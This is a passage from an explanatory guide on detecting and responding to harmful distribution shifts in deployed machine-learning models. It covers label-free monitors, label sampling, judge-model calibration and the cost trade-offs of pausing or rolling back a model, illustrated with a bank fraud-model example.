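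The researchers tested D3M on a harmless shift by training a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Over the following years the patients changed but the model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms with its limit set at 5%. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, performance dropped and D3M detected it. These results are encouraging, but gradual change in one set of hospital records is a fairly easy test of whether a monitor ignores harmless shifts.

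D3M works only if the alternative answers differ where the model is wrong. If every plausible version of the model learned from the old data that late-night gift card purchases are honest, they will all agree on the wrong answer once thieves start making those purchases.

### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

The bank has labels for old payments, so it can train a second model to predict which payments the fraud model gets wrong. Predicting these errors can be easier than detecting fraud, because they may be concentrated in a few recognisable groups. Amoukou and colleagues used this idea to build an alarm in 2024.

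They use part of the labelled data to train the error predictor and the rest to choose a threshold for its output. The threshold should catch as many bad errors as possible, but at most 20% of the cases above it can be ones the main model handled well. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the threshold.

For example, the predictor might select 8% of all payments in the reference period, made up of 7% that the fraud model got wrong and 1% that it got right. In the new country, the predictor selects 14%. If the selected payments that the model got right still make up no more than 1% of all payments, the model must be getting at least 13% wrong. The monitor raises an alarm if this figure exceeds the earlier 7% by more than the tolerance plus a margin for chance, which stays valid however often the bank checks.

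The researchers created more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets by withholding some groups from training and then reintroducing them. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The researchers also trained models on 2014 US census data from one state and applied them to other states and later years. In this test, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

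Those false alarm figures are shares of all alarms, so they aren't comparable with D3M's 10% limit, which is a share of unchanged batches. The experiments also used a tolerance of zero, so even a small rise in error counted as harmful.

The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors in the artificial shifts. They still worked because the monitor needs only a rough ranking of cases from low to high error.

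The guarantee against false alarms assumes that correctly handled cases above the limit don't become more common. This was true in about half of the experiments, and when it wasn't, the increase was often less than one percentage point. A new country could cause a larger increase, because its payments may have unusual addresses and hours that the predictor associates with errors, even if the fraud model handles them well. The predictor may also miss payments that the fraud model gets wrong for a new reason, because it has learned only from past errors.

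### Identifying the kind of shift when labels arrive quickly

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that also indicates which kind of shift has occurred. Its main test needs the true label for each case soon after the prediction, so it suits a recommender system better than a fraud model. A companion test uses only the inputs.

The main test ranks each new error among the errors from the reference period. With 99 reference cases, a new error larger than all but two of them gets a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03. If nothing has changed, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The monitor bets against this, much like the earlier betting test on wrong flags, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. Statisticians call the resulting score a conformal martingale.

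The companion test measures how far new inputs are from their nearest neighbours in the reference data. Once it detects a change, the monitor reweights the reference cases to resemble the new inputs, which makes the main score a weighted conformal martingale. The main test raises no alarm if the errors are no larger than expected from the reweighted cases. Operators use the two results together to tell a malfunction from unusual inputs.

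| Companion test on inputs | Main test on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | No alarm | Covariate shift that reweighting can account for |
| Change detected | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to account for |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept drift |

A failed join also changes the recorded inputs and increases the errors, so the monitor would probably misdiagnose it as an extreme covariate shift.

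Prinster and colleagues tested the monitor on a harmless shift in a US survey of medical spending. A standard version of the test raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted version's average over 200 runs stayed below its alarm threshold. They then brightened photographs, increasing both the share they altered and the amount of brightening. The weighted version raised an alarm for the most severe change but not for the mild or moderate ones.

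The results for harmful shifts are average delays, so they can't be converted into a detection rate. After concept drift in the medical data, the monitor needed about 116 labelled cases to raise an alarm, while an earlier test with the same 1% limit on false alarms needed 537. On two other datasets, the monitor needed 190 and 173 cases, compared with 603 and 803 for the earlier test.

### A test on tabular foundation models

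The most recent evidence, from November 2026, concerns tabular foundation models, which developers train on millions of synthetic tables. The user supplies a table with known answers and some new rows, and the model predicts the answers for those rows without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested a monitor called CALD on two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL, in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026).

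CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to answer a set of labelled reference rows correctly while contradicting its own earlier answers on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the reference rows, these goals conflict, and the loss (a measure of error) on the reference rows stays high. If the new rows are different, the model can meet both goals more easily, and the loss falls. To set the alarm threshold, CALD runs the same process on 50 batches from the reference distribution. It raises an alarm if the loss for the new batch is below the 5th percentile of those results.

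To score the monitors, the researchers needed a rule for which shifts were harmful. Take two samples of n answers each from a model whose accuracy hasn't changed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured accuracy is lower in the second sample by Δ or more is at most exp(−nΔ²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

Δ = √(ln 20 / n),

which is about 0.048 when n is 1,280. The researchers therefore called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points.

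This rule depends on the number of samples but not on the consequences of errors. With 128,000 samples, a fall of half a point would have counted as harmful. A bank might accept a fall of 4 points in a model that recommends credit cards but not in one that blocks payments.

By this rule, the shift was harmful in seven of the 14 datasets and harmless in the other seven. The table shows the alarm rates averaged over each group.

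| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Two-sample test (MMD) | 94% | 83% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance of these five, but plain confidence came close. The two-sample test detected nearly all the harmful shifts mainly because it raised an alarm for almost everything.

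The false alarm rates are much higher than CALD's guarantee of about 7% because the guarantee applies only when the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, and even a harmless shift changes it. In data on hospital readmissions for diabetes, CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though the model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

Whether some of the other alarms count as false depends on how large a fall in accuracy the operator tolerates. In a bank's marketing data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just short of the limit, and CALD almost always raised an alarm. An operator who tolerates a fall of only 3 points would consider those alarms correct.

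The table may also slightly overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers chose its learning rate separately for each dataset using data they knew had shifted, which an operator wouldn't have. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a limit shared by all monitors that work from internal representations. A shift does harm only if it brings in more inputs that the model gets wrong, but these monitors also respond to changes among inputs that the model gets right. They say that CALD cannot detect concept drift, adversarial inputs or engineering errors.

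### Two worlds with the same inputs

No method can detect every harmful shift without labels. The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with the same model f, the same labelled reference data and the same distribution of new inputs. In world A, f(x) is the right answer for every new input x. In world B, the right answer differs from f(x) on a set of inputs that the reference data don't cover, such as payments from a country with no history.

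A method without labels receives the model, the reference data and the new inputs. Since all of these have the same distribution in both worlds, so does anything the method calculates from them. Therefore

P(alarm in world B) = P(alarm in world A).

World A has no harm, so any alarm there is false. If the method keeps its false alarm rate in world A to 5%, it will detect the harm in world B at most 5% of the time. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help, because they too have the same distribution in both worlds.

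Suppose the fraud model flags 100 of the first 1,000 payments from the new country. If those 100 are fraudulent and the other 900 are honest, the model has made no mistakes. If the 100 are honest and another 100 are fraudulent, it has made 200. The payments, the scores and the model's confidence are identical in both cases, so operators can't use them to tell which case they are in. The same is true of familiar payments if concept drift is possible, because the old labels may no longer be right.

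*Learning to Test* (2026) proves a result of the same form for dynamical systems, such as machines whose motion follows equations. The proof adds a force that acts only in conditions absent from the baseline data, so no test on the available data can reveal it. For single inputs, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable in general. It can be learned only if the models are restricted or some known structure relates the old data to the new.

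Each method must therefore either use labels or assume something that rules out world B. Reweighting, for example, assumes that similar cases still have the same right answers. It also can't help with a country absent from the data, because there are no old cases from that country to reweight.

| Method | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The share of inputs below the threshold still equals the error rate | The model gives wrong answers with high confidence |
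| D3M | Models that fit the old data equally well disagree where the deployed one is wrong | They have all learned the same outdated pattern |
| Error predictor | Correctly handled cases that look error-prone don't become more common, and new errors resemble old ones | New customers look unusual but cause no errors, or cause errors of a new kind |
| CALD | Harmful inputs have different internal representations from the old ones | The right answers change while the inputs stay the same |
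| WATCH | Labels arrive soon after predictions | Labels take weeks |

An operator can test these assumptions on earlier shifts whose labels have since arrived. If the bank entered another country two years ago, it can run each method on the payments from its first few weeks there and compare the results with what investigators later found. A method that missed the problems then isn't worth relying on now, and even one that did well may fail in the next country, where fraud may follow different patterns.

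Even a few labels can distinguish the two worlds. If investigators check ten of the 100 flagged payments, they will find ten frauds in world A and none in world B.

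## Fourth check: get correct answers for a small sample

Labels for a few hundred recent cases show directly how often the model is right, which unlabelled data can't do. To get these labels without waiting weeks for chargebacks, the bank's investigators can take a random sample of payments and ask the customers whether they made them.

### Reviewing 400 flagged payments

If a share p of n randomly chosen cases is fraudulent, the 95% margin of error is about

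± 1.96 √[p(1 − p) / n].

Suppose investigators review 400 of the 4,000 payments flagged on the Monday when the flag rate doubled. If 200 are fraudulent, the estimated precision is 50%, plus or minus 5 points, about the same as in the reference period. If only 100 are fraudulent, it is 25%, plus or minus 4 points. That implies about 1,000 correct flags, the same as on an ordinary day, so the extra flags are mostly wrong.

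The margin of error depends on how many payments the investigators review and hardly at all on the total number of payments. A bank with ten times the traffic would need about the same number of reviews to get the same margin.

Forty reviews would distinguish 50% from 25% about 95% of the time. The other 360 help the team compare groups, such as new and old accounts, or detect a smaller drop. Either a failed join or an unfamiliar country could produce a result of 25%, so the team still needs the replay and the pipeline records to tell them apart.

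The sample has to be random. Payments that customers have complained about are more likely to be mistaken flags, and the payments with the highest scores are more likely to be frauds.

### Looking for missed frauds

To estimate how many frauds the model misses, the team needs a sample of the 96,000 unflagged payments. This sample must be larger than the sample of flagged payments because fraud is much rarer among unflagged ones.

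Suppose 0.2% of the payments a model leaves unflagged are normally fraudulent, and the rate has tripled to 0.6%. A sample of 400 unflagged payments would contain 0.8 frauds on average at the old rate and 2.4 at the new one. If the team treated three or more frauds as a warning, it would detect the change only 43% of the time. With a sample of 1,500, the averages would be 3 and 9. If the team then treated seven or more as a warning, it would detect the change 79% of the time, with about a 3% chance of a false alarm.

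Finding no frauds in 400 payments isn't very reassuring either, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 720 missed frauds a day.

The team can save work by sampling more heavily where it expects to find fraud. It might review one in ten of the payments that scored just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest, then count each fraud it finds as 10 or 100. This works well for fraud that scores just below the threshold. But a new kind of fraud may score very low, and then the estimate depends on a few cases that each count as 100.

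### Early labels

The labels that arrive first are rarely typical, because mistaken flags come to light sooner than frauds.

Suppose that within a week the bank has labels for 60% of the honest payments it flagged and 10% of the fraudulent ones. If half of the 4,000 flags are correct, it has labels for 1,200 honest payments and 200 fraudulent ones. Only 14% of the labelled flags are correct, compared with 50% of all flags.

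The bank can avoid this error by comparing labels of the same age. A week after an ordinary Monday, the labelled share was also 14%. If the join had failed and only a quarter of the flags were correct, the share would now be about 5%. This comparison assumes that labels arrive as quickly as they used to, which may not be true if a sale has overloaded the phone lines. The bank could instead follow every payment in a random sample until its outcome is known, which is slower but safer.

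### Outcomes that the model's decisions hide

A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback, so if the bank blocks every flagged payment, chargebacks reveal only the frauds the model missed. If a failed join doubled the number of flags, the extra flags would catch a few of those frauds by accident. Chargebacks would fall, and the model would appear to have improved.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart patients, credits Lakkaraju and others with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017. Hospitals have confirmed diagnoses only for patients whom doctors chose to test. In bail decisions, courts only learn whether defendants reoffend if a judge releases them.

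In simulations of deployed clinical models, *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found that using only the available labels could make a model seem as much as 20% worse at separating patients with a condition from those without it. The paper suggests that such an error might lead a team to scrap a sound model. When labels were missing completely at random, the estimates were less precise but not biased.

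Weighting can correct the error if the operator knows how likely each case was to get a label. If doctors test 80% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones, each tested patient counts as 1.25 in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. But a doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale, which the record doesn't mention. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that weighting on the recorded features can't remove this bias. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the average loss can't be determined without further assumptions.

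Random selection avoids the problem because the bank sets the chance of review itself. It could let a random 5% of flagged payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent, but on the Monday that might mean approving 100 frauds. Holding the payments and phoning the customers is cheaper.

A decision can also change the outcome, a complication that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds to the problem. If a hospital's warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the warning will look like a mistake. Reviewing a random sample of the records doesn't fix this. The fraud team doesn't have this problem, because whether a customer made a payment doesn't depend on what the bank did next.

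### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of a small sample by adding predicted labels for the remaining cases. These come from a helper model, which can be another model or even the deployed one. The estimated error is

η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + [average true loss on labelled cases − η × average predicted loss on labelled cases].

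The predicted loss is the deployed model's error measured against the helper's answers. The part in square brackets corrects for the helper's mistakes, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the labelled cases.

Suppose the helper marks 40% of the 3,600 unreviewed flags as wrong. It marks 42% of the 400 reviewed flags as wrong, but investigators find that 52% are. The helper's figure is 10 points too low on the reviewed flags, so with η = 1 the estimate is 40 + (52 − 42), or 50%.

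If the helper's verdicts correlate at 0.8 with the investigators', the margin of error falls from 5 points to about 3.5. Getting that margin without the helper would take about 800 reviews. With a correlation of 0.3, relying fully on the helper would widen the margin to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η continually, using only earlier data to keep the estimate unbiased.

The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began and an upper bound on the error in the reference period. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses, however bad the helper is. The labelled cases must still be a random sample of current traffic.

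Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, had already built a monitor that offers the same guarantee without the helper. It uses only true labels and can accept them late, in batches. Zhang and colleagues compared the two monitors with one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step.

| Test | Step at which the average error passed the limit | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with predictions added |
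|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

The predictions saved 30 to 40 labels, which is useful but modest. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm in the photograph test. In the language model test, the alarm came sooner with a better helper, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is higher than most operators would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

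Both monitors track the average error since they started, so a long good record can hide a new problem. If the error has been 5% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes 250 days to reach 7%. An operator worried about sudden faults should restart the average after each release or use a shorter window.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

After measuring a fall in accuracy, the operator can work out how much of it comes from a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the fraud model is right about 92% of payments by returning customers and 72% of those by new ones. (These figures could come from a set of difficult payments, since accuracy on all payments would be much higher.) Suppose also that returning customers used to make up 90% of the traffic and now make up 60%.

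| | Returning customers | New customers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 90% of traffic, 92% right | 10% of traffic, 72% right | 90% |
| Today's mix, old accuracies | 60% of traffic, 92% right | 40% of traffic, 72% right | 84% |
| Measured today | 60% of traffic | 40% of traffic | 78% |

The change in mix alone would lower accuracy from 90% to 84%. The other 6 points must come from changes within the groups.

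The team then needs the current accuracy in each group. If accuracy on returning customers' payments is still 92%, accuracy on new customers' payments must have fallen from 72% to 57%. This might happen if the new customers come from an unfamiliar country. If accuracy on new customers' payments is unchanged, accuracy on returning customers' payments must have fallen from 92% to 82%. This might happen if a failed join set old accounts' ages to zero.

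With 400 reviewed payments, the measured 78% has a margin of about 4 points, so the unexplained fall could be from 2 to 10 points. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) offers a sensible rule for credit models. The team investigates causes only if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance. If the interval shows a real fall but includes the tolerance, the team monitors more often. Otherwise, it does nothing further. The bank's interval of 2 to 10 points includes a tolerance of 3, so the bank should review more payments before it looks for causes within the groups.

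Wang's procedure then removes the effects of the product mix and of shifts in borrowers' characteristics, and treats what remains as a possible decline in the model. It handles products that are new since the reference period separately, because there is nothing to compare them with. Wang tested the procedure on simulated data. A failed join could look like a shift in borrowers' characteristics, which is a good reason to check the pipeline first.

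### Why methods divide the same fall differently

The split of 6 points for mix and 6 for changes within groups depends on changing the mix first. Suppose accuracy fell only for new customers, from 72% to 57%. Applying that fall first, to the old mix, lowers overall accuracy only from 90% to 88.5%, because few customers were new then. The change in mix then accounts for the other 10.5 points.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over the possible orders. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare old and new accuracy on a shared population, made up mostly of cases common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of a case x, its weight in the shared population is proportional to

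p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

In the example, that population is 82% returning customers. The old accuracies would give 88.4% on it and the new ones 85.6%, so changes within the groups account for 2.7 points.

| Method | Points from the mix | Points from changes within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 6 | 6 |
| Change the accuracies first | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 8.25 | 3.75 |
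| Shared population | 9.3 | 2.7 |

All four are correct, but they answer slightly different questions. Changing the mix first is usually the most useful for diagnosis, because it gives the accuracy to expect today if only the mix of customers had changed. The team should base repairs on the accuracy in each group, which doesn't depend on the method.

Cai and colleagues split the effect of the mix further, into the part due to familiar cases that were always hard and the part due to cases that were rare or absent in the old data. They tested this on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job, building a known cause into each test.

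| Model | Familiar but hard cases | Changed right answers | Unfamiliar cases | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Trained only on people up to 25, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Trained on too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the old data | 69% to 80% |

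In the Maryland case, the right answers seemed to have changed because the model lacked a relevant feature, and adding it worked without training on Maryland data. In the last case, reweighting the old data was enough, even though most of the loss came from unfamiliar people, which would suggest collecting new data.

The method needs labels from both periods and enough overlap between them, so it can't divide up a loss on payments from a country with no history. It also works only for average losses, so it doesn't apply directly to an F1 score.

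### Finding the feature responsible

Other methods try to identify which features caused a fall in performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* requires a causal graph (a map of which variables affect which), which few operators have. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement and adds confidence intervals. Its approach resembles the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s to explain income differences between groups.

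Average accuracy can hide a large fall in one group, so Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for groups whose accuracy fell by more than a set tolerance, then test which features could explain the fall. In one case, a model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1% of its accuracy overall when it moved from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, but 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients.

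The feature most likely at fault was the number of emergency department visits. It appeared to explain both a change in the patients and a change in how their features related to readmission, a combination that can mean a feature's definition has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted it differently. Once they corrected this, the test no longer detected a group harmed by a change in the patients, so part of the apparent difference between the populations came from a pipeline fault.

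In another case, a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance lost 13.7% of its accuracy in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUROC from 69% to 73%, while updating it only for the affected group and the demographic features raised the AUROC to 75%. The confidence intervals for 73% and 75% overlap, so the evidence that the narrower update was better overall is weak.

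### Human reviewers and automated judges

No later event, such as a chargeback, shows whether a chatbot's answer was good, so someone has to judge each one. Human reviewers can do this, but their standards drift too, and a team looking for a decline may see one that isn't there. Mixing in answers from the reference period and hiding the dates from reviewers helps.

Many operators use another language model as a judge because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Its raw scores are biased, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. Then

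raw score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) θ + (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 70%, a fall in true quality from 90% to 60% lowers the raw score only from 84% to 66%, a drop of 18 points instead of 30. The operator can correct for this by having people grade a sample, estimating q₀ and q₁ from it, and solving the equation for θ.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the corrected share of good answers is zero, about 200 human grades give an interval narrower than 10 points. By their formula, a service with 80% good answers would need about 560 grades, split evenly between good and bad answers.

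The correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same. New kinds of conversation can change them. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a judge can come to agree less with people, even if nobody has altered it, because the cases have changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one set of human grades for several models without justification, since a judge may make different mistakes on each. When two versions are almost tied, a small bias can make the worse one look better. An operator investigating a decline should therefore get new human grades for recent answers from the version in use.

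### When the judge changes

A change in the judge can make the chatbot appear to get worse when it hasn't. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's answers are good, but the judge becomes stricter and accepts 80% of good answers instead of 90%. The raw score falls from 84% to 75%. Using the old correction makes the error larger, because the estimated share of good answers then falls from 90% to 75%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, to tell a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot. As in a replay, the current judge keeps regrading the anchors alongside live answers. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

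Li tested the method with 200 anchors, regrading one for every five live answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and scored slightly more leniently, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It raised false alarms in about 3% of runs with no change. A common alternative, which repeats a z-test on recent scores after every new grade, raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot-answer runs with no change.

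A harsher judge is a more difficult test because it lowers the live scores too. The method therefore waits after an alarm on the live scores to see whether the anchor scores also fall. With a wait of 300 answers, it attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. With only 50 anchors, regraded a quarter as often, and a shorter wait, it attributed the drop to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

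In half of those 120 runs the chatbot had also got worse, and Li's rule still counts "judge" as the right verdict, so an operator who gets that verdict can't yet rule out a real decline. They need to recalibrate the judge or use human reviewers before dismissing the alarm.

A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models grade the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. A judge like that could miss a real decline in a chatbot because its scores would barely change.

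Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test grades before switching judges. If the new judge's scores differ from the old judge's by a constant amount, the operator can adjust for the difference. If the new judge ranks the answers differently, the operator should regrade the old answers or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the operator shouldn't use it.

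## Choosing whether to carry on, restrict, pause or roll back

The four checks often leave some doubt about the cause, and the system goes on making decisions while the operator investigates. The operator can let it carry on, restrict it to some of its inputs, pause it, or roll it back to an earlier version. The best choice depends on the likely cause and on how serious each possible mistake would be.

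### Matching the response to the cause

Rolling back the model fixes a faulty release but not a pipeline fault, which has to be repaired. After fixing a failed join, the bank must rescore the payments that the model scored using false account ages, because the repair doesn't help customers whose payments were already blocked.

If the model has a competence gap, the bank can restrict it by sending flagged payments from the unfamiliar country to human reviewers and leaving the rest to the model. Waymo similarly restricted its driverless cars in November 2026, when it paused freeway rides but kept serving city streets. If the bank can't tell which payments the model gets wrong, it makes sense to pause the model and use a fallback for every payment, but this can be expensive.

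Suppose that blocking an honest customer's payment costs the bank $30 in lost business, a fraud that gets through costs $500, and a reviewer's call to a customer costs $5. The unfamiliar country adds 2,000 mistaken flags a day, which cost $60,000 if the bank does nothing. Having reviewers call those customers before any payment is blocked costs $10,000. Pausing the model would cost more than doing nothing, because the model normally catches 1,000 frauds a day, and if a simple fallback rule caught only 600 of them, the other 400 would cost $200,000.

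If the model handles a shift well, it doesn't need to change. Retraining suits a lasting change that it doesn't handle, such as a permanent move into the new country. The bank first needs labels from the changed period, so a restriction may have to stay in place for weeks or months. Retraining is a poor response to a pipeline fault. A model retrained while the failed join was setting account ages to zero would learn that many accounts with an age of zero belong to honest, long-standing customers. Once the bank repaired the join, the model would underestimate the risk from accounts that really were new.

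Each response should have a visible effect. If it doesn't, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete.

| Cause | Response | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | Roll back | A replay matches the reference outputs, and the live flag rate returns to about 2% |
| Pipeline fault | Repair the pipeline and rescore the affected cases | The share of joins that find a match returns to 99% |
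| Competence gap | Restrict the model or use a fallback for the affected inputs, then retrain | Fewer honest customers in the new country lose payments, though the model's flag rate stays high |
| Shift the model handles | Carry on | About half of a random sample of flags are still correct |
| Lasting change in the right answers | Retrain on recent labels | The new model beats the old one on recent cases that neither trained on |

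### Deciding before the cause is certain

Suppose the flag rate doubled soon after the bank released a new version of the fraud model. Let p be the probability that the release is faulty, C₁ the cost of rolling back a sound release, and C₂ the cost of leaving a faulty one running until the bank next reviews the decision. If a rollback would cure the fault, the expected cost of rolling back is (1 − p) C₁ and the expected cost of carrying on is p C₂. Rolling back is cheaper when

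p C₂ > (1 − p) C₁, or p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

A needless rollback might cost the bank $20,000, mostly for engineers' time and for repeating the release. A fault that blocks 2,000 honest customers a day costs $60,000 a day. If the bank reviews the decision daily, rolling back has the lower expected cost once the probability of a fault exceeds 20,000/(20,000 + 60,000), or 25%. If nobody would review the decision again for three days, the fault would cost $180,000 and the threshold would be 10%.

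The formula should use the probability of a fault that a rollback would fix. In the earlier example of a bank with 20 models, about 54% of alarms came from real faults. If a rollback would fix all of those faults, the probability is well above the 25% threshold, and a bank that had to choose immediately should roll back. If it would fix only half of them, the probability is 27%, and the case for rolling back is much weaker.

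### What an hour's wait is worth

The bank can usually investigate before it chooses. Suppose a replay takes an hour and always gives the right answer, and a rollback would cure any fault. At a fault probability of 54%, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on all day | 0.54 × $60,000 | $32,400 |
| Roll back at once | 0.46 × $20,000 | $9,200 |
| Wait an hour for the replay, then act on it | 0.54 × $60,000 / 24 | $1,350 |

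Waiting is by far the cheapest choice, and would be cheaper than rolling back immediately even if the replay took six hours.

Real replays are sometimes wrong. If this one missed 10% of faults and wrongly reported a fault in 5% of sound releases, the expected cost of waiting would rise to about $4,900, mainly because a missed fault would continue for the rest of the day. That is still about half the cost of rolling back at once.

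The advantage of waiting shrinks as the bank becomes surer that the release is faulty. Once the probability of a fault exceeds about 89%, even a perfect one-hour replay isn't worth the delay. Waiting also has less advantage if rollbacks are cheap. If the bank could roll back and later restore the release for $2,000 in total, it could roll back first and run the replay afterwards at an expected cost of $920. Making rollbacks quick and easy to reverse therefore saves money even when the release turns out to be sound.

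The bank could also restrict the model for that hour by having reviewers check every flagged payment before blocking it. At the doubled rate, the model would flag about 167 payments in the hour, and checking them would cost about $830. If each check took a five-minute call, the bank would need 14 people free to make the calls.

### When the harm is severe or irreversible

If a fault can do serious harm within an hour, it is better to act before investigating. Suppose a faulty hospital model has a one in 200 chance of causing a death in any given hour, and the hospital counts a death as a loss of $12 million. The expected harm is then $60,000 an hour instead of $60,000 a day. With the same 54% probability of a fault and the same $20,000 cost for a needless rollback, waiting an hour has an expected cost of $32,400, compared with $9,200 for rolling back at once, so the hospital should roll back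 before running the replay.

Waiting an hour would be the better choice only if the probability of a fault were below 25%. If the hospital could not run a replay and the alternative to rolling back were to leave the model running all day, it should roll back if the probability of a fault were above about 1.4%.

Some hospitals will reasonably refuse to put a price on a death. They still have a reason to act early, because they can restore a release the next day if it proves sound, but they can't undo a death.

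The same formula works for a pause, as long as C₁ includes any harm that the model was preventing. If a hospital switches off a model that identifies patients who are getting worse, staff may miss some of those patients. Without extra nurses to check on patients, the pause could do more harm than the fault.

### How rollbacks fail

A rollback can leave the problem in place or add a new one. The old version may no longer fit current data. Suppose a supplier started sending a bank payment amounts in cents in March, and the bank's developers changed the next release of its fraud model to divide them by 100. If the bank returns to the February version, the model will treat a $40 purchase as $4,000. The February version also won't have been trained on kinds of fraud that appeared later. The bank can catch the first problem in minutes by running the old version on a few hundred of today's payments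 before switching. To find the second, it needs recent payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate.

Rolling back does not fix a fault in a component that the old and new versions share, as Cloudflare's engineers found when they moved two services to older software that read the same bad file. Returning the whole system to an earlier state, including its data tables and settings, avoids this problem but can remove good changes, such as a security fix.

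Overlapping faults make the result of a rollback hard to interpret. Suppose a faulty release and a failed join each add one percentage point to the flag rate, raising it from 2% to 4%. Rolling back the release lowers the rate only to 3%. If the alert limit is 2.5%, the alert stays on, and the team may wrongly conclude that the release was sound and redeploy it.

It is harder still when either fault alone could cause the whole rise, for example because both set the same account ages to zero. The rate then stays at 4% whether the team undoes only the release or repairs only the join, so a team that tested one at a time would wrongly rule out both. The team can instead replay stored payments through all four combinations without touching the live system. With five possible faults there would be 32 combinations, so it is easier to start from a complete version that worked and add the changes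 back one by one. The complaints about Claude Code came from three separate changes, and undoing any one of them would have left the other two in place.

People also adapt to a release, even a faulty one. If a new language model wraps its code in extra markup, developers will change their applications to expect it, and a rollback may break those applications. Fraud reviewers who have learned to dismiss flags on new accounts may keep dismissing them after a rollback makes the flags reliable again. An operator can reduce this problem by rolling back early and warning users first.

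Finally, the switch takes time and can go wrong. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

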